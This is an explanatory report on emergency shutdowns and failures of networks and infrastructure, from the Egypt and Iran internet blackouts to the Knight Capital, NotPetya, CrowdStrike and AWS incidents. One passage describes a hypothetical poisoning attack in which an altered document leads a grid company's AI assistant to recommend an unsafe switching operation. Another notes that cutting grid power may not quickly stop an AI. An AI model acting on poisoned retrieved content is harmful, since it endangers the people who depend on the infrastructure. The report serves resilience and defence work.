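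| 09:56 | More than 2,500 are back |

The main providers went offline at slightly different times, but Dainotti and colleagues warn against inferring the order of the decisions from this. The data do show close coordination. Most of the country went offline within about twenty minutes, and reconnecting it later took a little under half an hour.

The provider that lasted until 31 January served the Egyptian stock exchange and two large banks, which may be why the government spared it at first. Some of the state provider's addresses stayed reachable through foreign carriers. The shutdown also missed every visible address block that used IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, which was little used at the time. Dainotti and colleagues think this was probably an oversight.

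Machines on a network that has lost its route may still be able to send traffic out. Dainotti and colleagues saw this by monitoring a large range of unused addresses, where most of the traffic comes from malicious programs that scan at random. Packets that looked like Conficker's kept arriving from Egypt during the shutdown, though in smaller numbers, and some came from networks that had lost their routes. A worm can apparently keep searching for victims from inside a country that is officially offline, although it cannot complete an infection that depends on a reply.

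Programs that waited for orders behaved differently. On 31 January, a botnet began a coordinated scan from thousands of machines around the world. Bots in Egypt seem to have missed the order, but they joined the scan soon after the country's routes came back. The shutdown had cut them off from their controller but left them installed, so they could be used again as soon as it ended.

The OECD estimated at the time that the five-day shutdown had cost Egypt at least $90 million in telephone and internet services, not counting losses in tourism and other trade. The protests continued, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Dainotti and colleagues think the shutdown may even have brought more people onto the streets.

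Libya tried several methods during its own uprising that year. In two night-time shutdowns in February, the state internet provider withdrew its routes. In a longer shutdown that began on 3 March, the routes stayed up while filters discarded the traffic. Traffic from Libyan customers of a foreign satellite company also collapsed during the February shutdowns, even though the company's route never disappeared. Dainotti and colleagues suspect that the government jammed the satellite signal.

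### Iran, 2026

Iran has since made filtering its standard method. Most of its foreign traffic passes through the state-run Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), and a research institute runs a second gateway, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). Iran still withdrew some routes during a 2019 shutdown, when the share of its address blocks visible to the world fell from 85% to 55%, but it withdrew almost none in 2026.

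Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, measured two nationwide shutdowns in 2026, from 8 to 25 January and from 1 March to 26 May. The second lasted 86 days, the longest documented in Iran. The researchers compared BGP records with daily scans by the company Censys, which counts the machines that respond across the internet, and with their own test connections from five cities abroad.

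Before the January shutdown, Censys could see about 935,000 machines in Iran. By 24 January, it could see 19,000. During the second shutdown, the number settled at 10,000 to 11,000, about 1% of the normal level. Separately managed networks collapsed together, which points to blocking at the gateway rather than by each provider. In April, between 96.5% and 97.4% of address blocks gave no reply to test connections. Firewalls and unused addresses also give no reply, so this percentage does not exactly measure the blocking. But tests from five cities gave nearly the same result for 18 days, and then about 430 address blocks changed state everywhere within one 18-hour window on 26 May.

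Somebody who watched only BGP would have missed both the shutdown and its end. The Censys counts were also misleading. After each restoration, they climbed to about 3.6 times their original level, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to gateway equipment that was sending identical empty replies for addresses with no machine behind them. Similar false replies made the count rise sevenfold in the middle of the second shutdown, when nothing had reopened. Confirming that a network is off or back on therefore requires at least two kinds of measurement.

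The machines that stayed reachable behind the gateway were mainly infrastructure: parts of the mobile networks, hosting companies, the state backbone and TIC's own equipment. Others only appeared to survive, because their traffic never crossed the gateway. About 98% of the traffic routes to ArvanCloud, which delivers web content, went through sites abroad. Five of the 15 address blocks held by SabaIdea, an Iranian video company, ran partly through a British content network. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka argue that TIC could not block those five without disrupting the British network's other customers.

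Satellite links gave people another way around the gateway. Aceto et al. discuss the use of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in January, and tools that pass messages from device to device. It is unclear how much traffic got out this way, because scans from abroad would not count it as part of Iran's normal network.

Much less changed inside the country. Iran has built a National Information Network that keeps domestic connections working when the country is cut off from the global internet, so that government and critical services can continue. This makes an 86-day shutdown possible. It also means that measurements from abroad cannot show what was running inside Iran. A harmful program with copies there could have kept spreading between Iranian machines throughout the shutdown.

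A shutdown does damage sooner in a country without such a separation. When the Taliban government cut off Afghanistan's internet for about two days from 29 September 2025, telephone service also failed because it used the same fibre-optic lines. The press reported cancelled flights, closed banks and aid agencies falling back on radio.

### How much one refuge matters

The Conficker response depended on every registry cooperating. If version C's 50,000 daily names were spread evenly over 110 top-level domains, each domain would have about 455. If a single registry refused to block its share and the worm's author registered all 455, a machine that picked 500 of the 50,000 names at random would have about a 99% chance of trying at least one of them that day, so blocking by the other 109 registries would have almost no effect. Even one unblocked name would let the author send an update to about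 1% of the machines, and these could pass it on to others directly.

A registry with no wish to protect criminals may still refuse to help, because it lacks the staff or because its country's law protects owners from losing their names without a hearing. China blocked its share of the earlier names quickly, and by some accounts took over names that people already owned without checking them first. That would have caused serious protest in most countries. The faster procedure worked better as an emergency stop, but it gave owners of legitimate sites no chance to object.

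After Conficker, ICANN set up a process that lets the registries of generic domain endings such as .com get contract waivers quickly in an emergency. This removes one cause of delay but not the main one. Piscitello points out that even with formal arrangements, some registries would be unwilling to take part or to continue indefinitely.

Finding an action that needs few people's consent helps more. Hutchins needed nobody's agreement to register the WannaCry domain name. The Emotet operation needed cooperation from the countries where the servers stood, not from every country with an infected computer. If each party independently does its part in time with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them do is 92% for eight parties and 33% for 110. Conficker's author raised the number of parties the defenders needed from eight to 110 in about two months by changing the worm's formula for generating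 domain names.

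## From 2012: switching off software that operations depend on

A company can switch off its own software without asking a hundred registries for help. But doing so may also stop its trading, deliveries or factories, so managers have to weigh the harm of stopping against the harm of waiting, often before they know what has gone wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

At Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, waiting did far more harm than a prompt stop would have. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems began buying and selling shares that neither the firm nor its customers wanted. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains what happened.

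The system, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the stock exchanges. In the days before 1 August, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one. That server still had Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

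Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested Power Peg again. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete. SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large holding build up in one of the firm's accounts, but they couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from because the account collected shares from several sources.

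The technology team looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Going back to the last working version is normally a sensible first step, but orders were still arriving with the flag and the old version also contained Power Peg, so the change spread the fault to those seven servers.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and no circuit breaker to stop it automatically at a preset threshold. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to the system that sent orders. By the end, Knight had about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these grew at a steady pace, they passed the limit within the first second.

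The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required such a connection. A broker must have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits. It must also have controls that block orders that are probably mistakes, judging by their price, size or duplication of earlier orders. The broker must document its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

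An automatic stop can also trigger by mistake. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, so a false alarm that halted the whole firm would have delayed many customers' orders. But customers can usually take an order to another broker, and a router that sends no orders does little damage, so the case for an automatic stop is about as strong here as it ever gets. A stop would not have undone the trades already made, though, and Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought by then.

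### NotPetya at Maersk

The Danish shipping company Maersk did shut down its network in an emergency, but by then most of the damage was done. On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya hit companies that did business with Ukraine. The attackers had hidden it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, which Maersk ran on one server.

NotPetya spread from there through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who can use which machines. Companies use it so that staff can log in anywhere with one account and administrators can manage every office from one place, and much the same features make it useful to intruders. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises* describes how intruders use it to gain higher privileges and move across a network.

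Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, explained in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019) how NotPetya got administrator access at the company. The day before the attack, an administrator with rights over the whole domain had logged in to the M.E.Doc server, made an inventory and logged out. NotPetya stole that administrator's credential from the server. Maersk had already patched the Windows flaw that WannaCry used, but with the credential NotPetya didn't need it.

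According to Banks, NotPetya infected 55,000 personal computers and 7,000 servers in seven minutes. If it started from a single machine, the number infected would have doubled about every 26 seconds. The counts are rough, since the same article puts Maersk's total at 6,200 servers. Banks guessed that 400 to 500 machines would have been affected if administrators had held their rights only when they needed them, and for a limited time.

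When Maersk's operations centre noticed offices dropping off the network, Banks ordered a full shutdown. It took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025). Andy Greenberg's 2018 *Wired* article puts it at a little over two hours and describes staff running through the corridors to tell colleagues to unplug their computers. By either account, disconnecting the network took many times longer than NotPetya took to spread across it. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

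Losing the network also made the response harder. The office phones ran over it, so Banks had his assistant write phone numbers on paper, and staff used WhatsApp groups. The entry gates at the Copenhagen office stopped working. Maersk had usable backups of some systems, but the index to them was on an infected server.

The worst loss was Active Directory. Maersk had many copies that kept each other up to date, which protected against the failure of any one of them, but NotPetya could reach every copy that was online. One copy survived because a power cut in Lagos had switched off the server that held it. Greenberg also credits a power cut but puts the server in Ghana. The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that Maersk flew the copy out and needed nine days to restore Active Directory. Andy Powell, the company's head of security,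 thought the target should be 24 hours. Banks thinks the surviving copy shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks.

The obvious precaution is to deliberately keep a copy offline. Banks suggested disconnecting backups in weekly rotation, but said this was harder with cloud backups, which are easy to disconnect but difficult to reconnect. Maersk also began to disconnect suspicious machines automatically, before investigating them. When a related program called Bad Rabbit reached an employee's computer in Russia, it spread no further. A response that takes seconds has a chance of stopping a program that needs seven minutes, though Bad Rabbit is only one case, reported by the man who introduced the system.

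Ships and ports kept working in the meantime. Banks said that 95% of containers arrived on time, because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the papers later. Staff opened containers to find out what was in them. In 2019 Banks put the cost at $350 million in lost revenue, and in 2025 at $700 million, not counting lost revenue.

### Colonial Pipeline's decision to stop

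Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the Gulf coast to the eastern United States. On 7 May 2021, the company discovered that criminals had encrypted some of its business computers and wanted a ransom. The company shut down the pipeline, although nobody has shown that the criminals reached the computers that control it.

Colonial Pipeline said it shut down to keep the attack from spreading to the control systems. Staff did not yet know how far the intruders had got. *Colonial Pipeline CEO Testifies Multiple Times Before Congress After Shutdown* quotes the chief executive, Joseph Blount, as calling the shutdown "absolutely the right decision" and one that employees had trained for. CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported at the time that the company also worried it could not bill customers correctly.

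The pipeline began to restart on 12 May, five days later, and deliveries took several more days to return to normal. According to Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned*, the attack affected 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply, pushed up prices and led to shortages at filling stations. Panic buying made the shortages worse.

With hindsight, the shutdown may have prevented nothing, but when the staff made the decision, they couldn't rule out that an intruder would soon be able to open valves and start pumps. If an attack on the controls would have done 20 times as much harm as a five-day stop, stopping made sense as long as they put the chance of such an attack above 5%. A stopped pipeline is also physically safe, unlike a stopped power grid. The better criticism is that Colonial could not quickly establish that its controls were clean, or run the pipeline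 without the systems it distrusted.

The US pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, made part of this criticism a year later. It proposed a penalty of $986,400 and alleged that poor planning for a manual shutdown and restart had added to the national impact, according to Luczak's *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline*. Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* adds that Colonial had allegedly failed to test its communication plan for manual operation at six sites between Louisiana and New Jersey.

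These were allegations, and testing a communication plan is a modest requirement. Full manual operation would have been much harder. Blount (2021) says in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* that the company had about 950 employees, or one for every six miles of pipeline. Most of them presumably do not operate valves or pumps.

### Jaguar Land Rover

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, made a similar decision at the end of August 2025, when it found intruders in its network and shut down its systems to limit the damage. Its factories were idle from 1 September until a phased restart began on 8 October. Output returned to normal around mid-November.

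The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses the cost of cyber incidents, put the loss to the British economy at about £1.9 billion, with a likely range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It estimated that over half of this fell on JLR and that more than 5,000 organisations suffered losses. Parts suppliers still had to pay workers and rent while they had no deliveries to make. The government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion so that JLR could support them.

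The estimate covers the attack and the shutdown together, and outsiders can't separate the two. JLR has not published a technical account, so it is unclear which systems the intruders had damaged and which the company switched off as a precaution. In late September, before everything was clean and while the assembly lines were still idle, JLR restored the systems for paying suppliers and distributing spare parts. This seems to have been the right order, because suppliers that went bankrupt during the shutdown couldn't have delivered parts when production resumed.

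### How failures pass between networks

JLR's suppliers failed, or nearly did, because of a shutdown in another company's network. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) built the best-known mathematical model of such cascades in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*. The model has two networks, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each power station is paired with one communication node, and neither works without the other. A station or node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest working group in its own network.

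An example with five power stations and five control nodes shows what happens. The power lines connect the stations in a row, 1–2–3–4–5, while the control cables connect the nodes in a different order, 2–5–1–4–3.

1. Station 5 fails. The other four stations are still connected.
2. Control node 5 loses its power. It was the only link between node 2 and the rest, so node 2 fails too.
3. Station 2 loses its control node. This separates station 1 from stations 3 and 4, and station 1 fails.
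4. Control node 1 loses its power. Nodes 3 and 4 are still connected to each other, and the cascade ends.

One station's failure has put three of the five stations out of action. If the power grid had not depended on the control network, the other four would have kept running.

For very large random networks, the outcome follows from a short equation. Let p be the fraction of stations that survive the first failure, k the average number of links per station, and P the fraction still working at the end. For a single network,

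P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of a station's links leads to the working group. With two networks that depend on each other, a station needs such a link in both, so the expression is squared:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

With an average of four links, the equations give these results:

| Stations lost at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
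|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | Almost none |

The single network shrinks gradually and keeps a connected core until three-quarters of its stations are gone. The dependent pair holds up fairly well and then collapses completely when the initial loss rises by one percentage point. An emergency stop removes stations just as a fault does, so operators who shut down a dependent system one part at a time may get no warning before all of it collapses.

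Real infrastructure differs from the model. Telephone exchanges have batteries and hospitals have generators, so they can run without the grid for hours or days. Later work by members of the same group found that the collapse becomes gradual when fewer nodes depend on the other network. The model also leaves out the physics of electricity. Being connected to the grid does not guarantee power, and when a line fails, another line far from the first fault can take over its load, overheat and fail too.

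*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) compared the simple model with more realistic simulations of power grids. In all but the most extreme case, closer coupling between power and communications made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could see trouble and correct it. The simple model can therefore show that a sudden collapse is possible, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a particular shutdown would do.

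Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of AI risks in critical infrastructure, that companies with no cable or pipe in common can still fail together if they use the same AI model, data or software supplier. In their main example, which is hypothetical, a grid company's AI assistant draws on a document that an attacker has altered and recommends an unsafe switching operation, and other tools then reuse the same wrong information. Nobody has reported a blackout that began this way, but NotPetya spread in a similar way through a shared accounting program.

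### Separating control systems so that they can run alone

The usual precaution is segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and allowing only a few, closely watched connections between them. In industry, the most important boundary separates office computers from operational technology, the computers that control machinery. If the boundary is good, staff can cut the connections across it and keep the plant running, which engineers call islanding.

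In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and three other American agencies issued *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*. It advises operators to take control systems off the public internet, replace default passwords, secure remote access, separate office networks from control networks, and practise running the plant by hand. It also advises them to test islanding, backups and standby systems routinely.

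*Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies published in January 2026, also recommends that each operator have an isolation plan. The plan has to cover more than how to disconnect, because a control room may get its weather forecasts, fuel orders or login checks from the office side and would lose them. Maersk would have had this problem even with a perfect boundary if the machines on the protected side had still relied on Active Directory to check logins.

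Segmentation is a continuing expense and inconvenience, and companies have good reasons to connect their plants. Engineers can diagnose faults remotely, and a factory that receives orders immediately needs less stock. Over the years, staff add connections for such purposes and forget to document them. A plant may therefore be less isolated than its plans show, and the surest way to find out is to disconnect it as a test.

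### Whether people can take over by hand

Manual fallback has worked in several attacks. In December 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the remote-control equipment. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The companies ran parts of their networks manually for a long time afterwards. They could do this because they still had staff who knew the substations, and the switches could still be operated by hand.

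The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro had more mixed results when ransomware hit it in March 2019. It isolated its plants and switched to manual procedures. The smelters kept producing at close to their normal rate, but several days later the division that shapes aluminium into parts for customers was running at only about half of its own. Its factories needed the details of each order, which were on the computers, while the smelters made much the same product every day.

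Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still handle the controls and read the instruments reasonably well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. A drill in which operators only turn valves by hand could therefore miss the skills they are most likely to have lost.

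The most direct evidence on AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point out growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months.

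The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop, and findings about bowel examinations may not apply to pipelines. But the result is worrying for anyone who plans to switch off an AI in an emergency and have staff carry on without it, because that plan depends on staff being as skilled as they were before the AI was introduced.

Some industrial plants are also becoming more dependent on software. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that an AI had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days in a row. Experienced operators had been adjusting the column's valves themselves because ordinary control software could not handle it well. The plant later adopted the AI for regular use. The column probably runs more steadily now, but the operators no longer get daily practice at one of the harder jobs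 in the plant.

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies warned in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They advised operators to keep a way of running without it. Chemical plants usually have a separate safety system that can shut a unit down within seconds if the pressure or temperature gets too high, whatever the AI does, but this system protects the people nearby and doesn't keep the plant running.

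To find out whether they can run the unit without the AI, operators would have to switch it off for a day or more, with the safety system still on, and measure how long the staff take to get the unit stable. The test would be fairer if the shift included recent recruits, not only veterans who ran the unit before the AI came. Each test reduces production somewhat, and managers may find that hard to justify while the AI is working well.

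## From 2021: cloud, telecom and device failures that blocked their own repair

Since 2021 several large networks and cloud services have gone down by accident, and detailed accounts of these outages are available. They provide evidence that deliberate tests don't, since nobody switches off a national telephone network for a day to study the effects.

These accidents are better evidence about the side effects of a sudden stop, and about how hard it is to restart, than about whether an emergency shutdown would work. Nobody was trying to stop a harmful program, and the operators wanted everything back as soon as possible. The side effects of a planned shutdown might also differ, because the operators in these accidents had no warning, whereas someone who plans a shutdown may be able to choose the hour and alert hospitals.

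### Facebook loses its own tools

Facebook's backbone, its own network with tens of thousands of miles of optical fibre, connects its data centres. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity, but it disconnected every data centre. According to Facebook (2021), a program that checks such commands should have blocked this one but had a bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about that program, a spokesman had nothing to add.

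The fault then spread to DNS. Facebook's smaller sites around the world run the DNS servers that tell other computers where to find the company's servers, and they use BGP to announce their own addresses. A site that loses contact with the data centres withdraws its announcement. This makes sense when one site has a bad connection, because the others can answer in its place. On 4 October every site lost contact at once and withdrew its announcement, so nobody outside could reach the DNS servers, although they still worked. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* compares the effect to someone pulling the cables out of all the data centres at once.

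Engineers couldn't log in to the data centres in the usual way because the network was down, and the loss of DNS broke many of the tools they used to investigate outages. The out-of-band access also failed, and Facebook didn't explain why in its account. A member of a network operators' mailing list, NANOG (2021), asked whether that access had also depended on DNS, in which case it wasn't independent of the systems that had failed.

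Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where its own security slowed them down. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook considers better day-to-day security worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That is probably right, but the same security measures would also delay staff who had to stop the machines by hand.

The accident isolated the equipment quickly and thoroughly. It would have made a poor shutdown, because much of the equipment stayed on while the people responsible for it could neither monitor it nor send it commands.

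After repairing the backbone, staff brought services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and the surge from all users returning at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff had practised gradual restoration in "storm" drills, which take a service or a whole region offline, but they had never rehearsed the loss of the entire backbone.

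### Rogers and the emergency calls

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, had a longer outage on 8 July 2022. More than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for nearly 24 hours.

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian telecoms regulator, traces the outage to the sixth step of a seven-step upgrade. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter from some routers to tidy up their settings. Without it, those routers sent a flood of routing information to the network's core routers, which had no limit on how much they would accept. The core began to fail within two minutes. Rogers had initially rated the upgrade as high risk, but its formula lowered the rating after earlier steps succeeded. By the sixth step the rating was "low", so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory.

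The mobile and fixed networks shared this core with the management network, which engineers use to reach equipment and repair it. The operations centre had no backup line from another company, and most staff relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet. They took over two hours to reach the operations centre, and Rogers took nearly five hours to send other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites.

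At first Rogers engineers couldn't read the error logs on the failed routers, and they needed about 14 hours to find the cause. The company had made several changes that night, which made it harder to decide which one to undo, and technicians initially focused on the wrong routers. At 6:00 the company's technology chief warned his counterparts at Bell and Telus about possible cyberattacks.

A mobile phone that can't find its own carrier's signal can normally use another network to call 9-1-1. But Rogers's transmitters were still working, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call. Some calls got through over older 2G and 3G equipment, and some newer phones switched networks automatically. Customers could also have tried removing their SIM cards, but Rogers did not tell them this. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that route 9-1-1 calls.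 The share of calls that succeeded is blacked out in the published review.

These callers would have been better off if the mobile network had failed completely. Switching off the transmitters would presumably have made their phones search for another signal, but Rogers had lost access to the systems that managed its wireless network. Anyone planning to shut down a network therefore needs to work out what the devices at its edge will do when the core shuts down, and to keep a way of switching off the edge too.

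The outage also disrupted Interac, which handles electronic payments and transfers in Canada, so it affected people who were not Rogers customers. Public emergency alerts could not reach Rogers phones. The company that distributes the alerts learned of the outage from the news and then contacted Rogers.

When the core network came back, Rogers limited how fast phones could rejoin, because millions of phones registering at the same time can overload the equipment and bring it down again. Engineers call this a signalling storm. Rogers had learned to limit reconnections after an earlier outage in April 2021, and Xona Partners credit the practice with a smoother recovery.

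### Computers that could not receive the repair

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes the Falcon sensor, which runs on customers' machines and looks for attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty file that left more than 8 million Windows systems restarting over and over, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number at over 8.5 million. Customers had to repair these computers wherever the machines were located, whereas Facebook and Rogers could send engineers to a limited number of buildings.

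CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the definitions behind the file, which called for 21 pieces of information, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the mismatch had no effect. The new file required the sensor to check that position, so the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

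CrowdStrike withdrew the file, reportedly after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, including any switched off that morning, but did not help many that had already crashed. The sensor loads early when a computer starts, to catch malicious programs that also start early. An affected machine therefore tended to crash again before it could download a correction.

Someone often had to go to the machine, start Windows in a limited mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key, which was hard to get if it was stored on a server that had also crashed. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs by hand would take about 2.1 million hours of work.

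An order to stop can fail for the same reasons as an order to repair. The device has to be switched on, connected and able to run the program that receives orders. A laptop switched off in a drawer won't receive the order, and will run the old software again when someone opens it months later. Designers can prevent this by requiring the software to get permission from a server each time it starts, but then it stops working for everyone whenever that server is down.

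The accident stopped millions of computers quickly. A supplier whose software runs deep inside its customers' machines can evidently shut them down, but it may not be able to restart them remotely. This was an easier case than a harmful program would be, because the owners wanted the repair and helped with it.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July, five days after the faulty update, and about 99% by 29 July, and that the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. These percentages compare all Windows sensors with the number before the update, including those on machines that never crashed, so they don't show what share of the crashed machines was still out of action after five days.

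### Why AWS took twelve hours longer than the repair

In October 2025 a DNS fault at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disrupted us-east-1, its region in Northern Virginia. Signal and Snapchat were among the services affected, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. As of July 2026, the outage was still the latest event in AWS's list of major disruptions.

The fault began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the database's DNS entry lost its addresses. One program plans which addresses should answer requests, and three copies of a second program, which run independently for reliability, write these plans into DNS. That night one copy was applying an old plan unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but it did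 not check again. Meanwhile, another copy applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the newer plan with its old one, which the other copy deleted. This left the entry empty, and the automatic system could not correct it.

Engineers restored the entry by hand in about two and a half hours, but recovery took another twelve.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, 23:48 | The DNS entry for DynamoDB becomes empty |
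| 20 October, 00:38 | Engineers find the fault |
| 02:25 | They restore the entry, but customers can't start new rented servers |
| 04:14 | They limit incoming requests and begin restarting the system that manages the servers |
| 05:28 | New servers start again, though their network settings arrive late |
| 10:36 | Network settings arrive at normal speed |
| 13:50 | Starting new servers works normally, without limits |
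| 14:20 | The event ends, apart from some databases that need until the next morning |

AWS keeps track of its physical machines through leases, which both sides have to renew every few minutes. Renewal needed DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, so many machines needed new leases at once that requests timed out while waiting and went back into the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, meaning the system was fully busy but made no progress.

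As a hypothetical example, suppose the system can grant 1,000 leases a minute and a request expires after five minutes. If 4,000 machines are waiting, they all get leases within four minutes, but if 50,000 are waiting, only the first 5,000 can get theirs in time. The other requests expire, and the machines send new ones, which join the queue behind the expired ones. Unless the system discards the expired requests, it wastes most of its time on them. If the engineers clear the queue and admit 4,000 machines at a time, all 50,000 have leases in about 50 minutes.

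AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several other measures before they cleared the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting the servers that granted leases. The Pragmatic Engineer criticizes AWS's summary for leaving out why the outage took so long to resolve. The criticism is partly fair, since the summary describes each delay in detail but doesn't explain why nobody had prepared for so many leases to expire together.

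Another delay came from an automatic safety check that removes servers from use if they seem broken. New servers went into use before their network settings arrived, so the check removed working equipment as faulty. At 9:36 engineers switched off the part of the check that removed whole groups of servers. As with Facebook's DNS sites, a rule that handles one broken machine well did damage when many machines seemed broken at once.

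Rented servers that were already running stayed on throughout, as AWS intends. But a physical machine without a lease could not process changes to the state of the servers on it, and AWS counts shutting down as such a change. A customer who urgently wanted to stop a server through AWS that night may have had trouble. Some customers couldn't sign in to the management website, even for regions outside Virginia, and nobody could open a support case until 2:40.

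### Data centres that leave the power grid together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found in its *Incident Review* that the line's own protection had worked properly. It disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, three times from each end. Because the fault was permanent, this caused six dips in voltage within 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

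Data centres run on batteries during such dips, and many return to the grid as soon as the dip ends. But some sites also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

The computers themselves did not have to stop, because the data centres had switched them to backup power. A government that tried to stop an AI by cutting only a data centre's grid supply might therefore have to wait for the generators to run out of fuel.

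Grid operators have always had to plan for the sudden loss of a power station, but they had not planned to lose so much demand at once. When demand drops suddenly, generation briefly exceeds it, so the supply's frequency rises. Voltage also rises because the lines carry less power. In 2024 the frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047, which was harmless, but operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage.

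A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings from the grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion. A conductor came loose from a line at 7:56 in the morning, and data centres moved about 3,000 megawatts to backup power. Losing that demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,100 megawatts to leave the grid about a minute later. PJM puts the total slightly lower, at about 3,800 megawatts, over a fifth of the demand in Dominion's area at the time. The grid's frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to grid power within half an hour.

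PJM reports that Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. For an owner, disconnecting early is the cautious choice, because backup power protects the computers and the cooling. But as in the cascade models, one group's disconnection can trigger another's.

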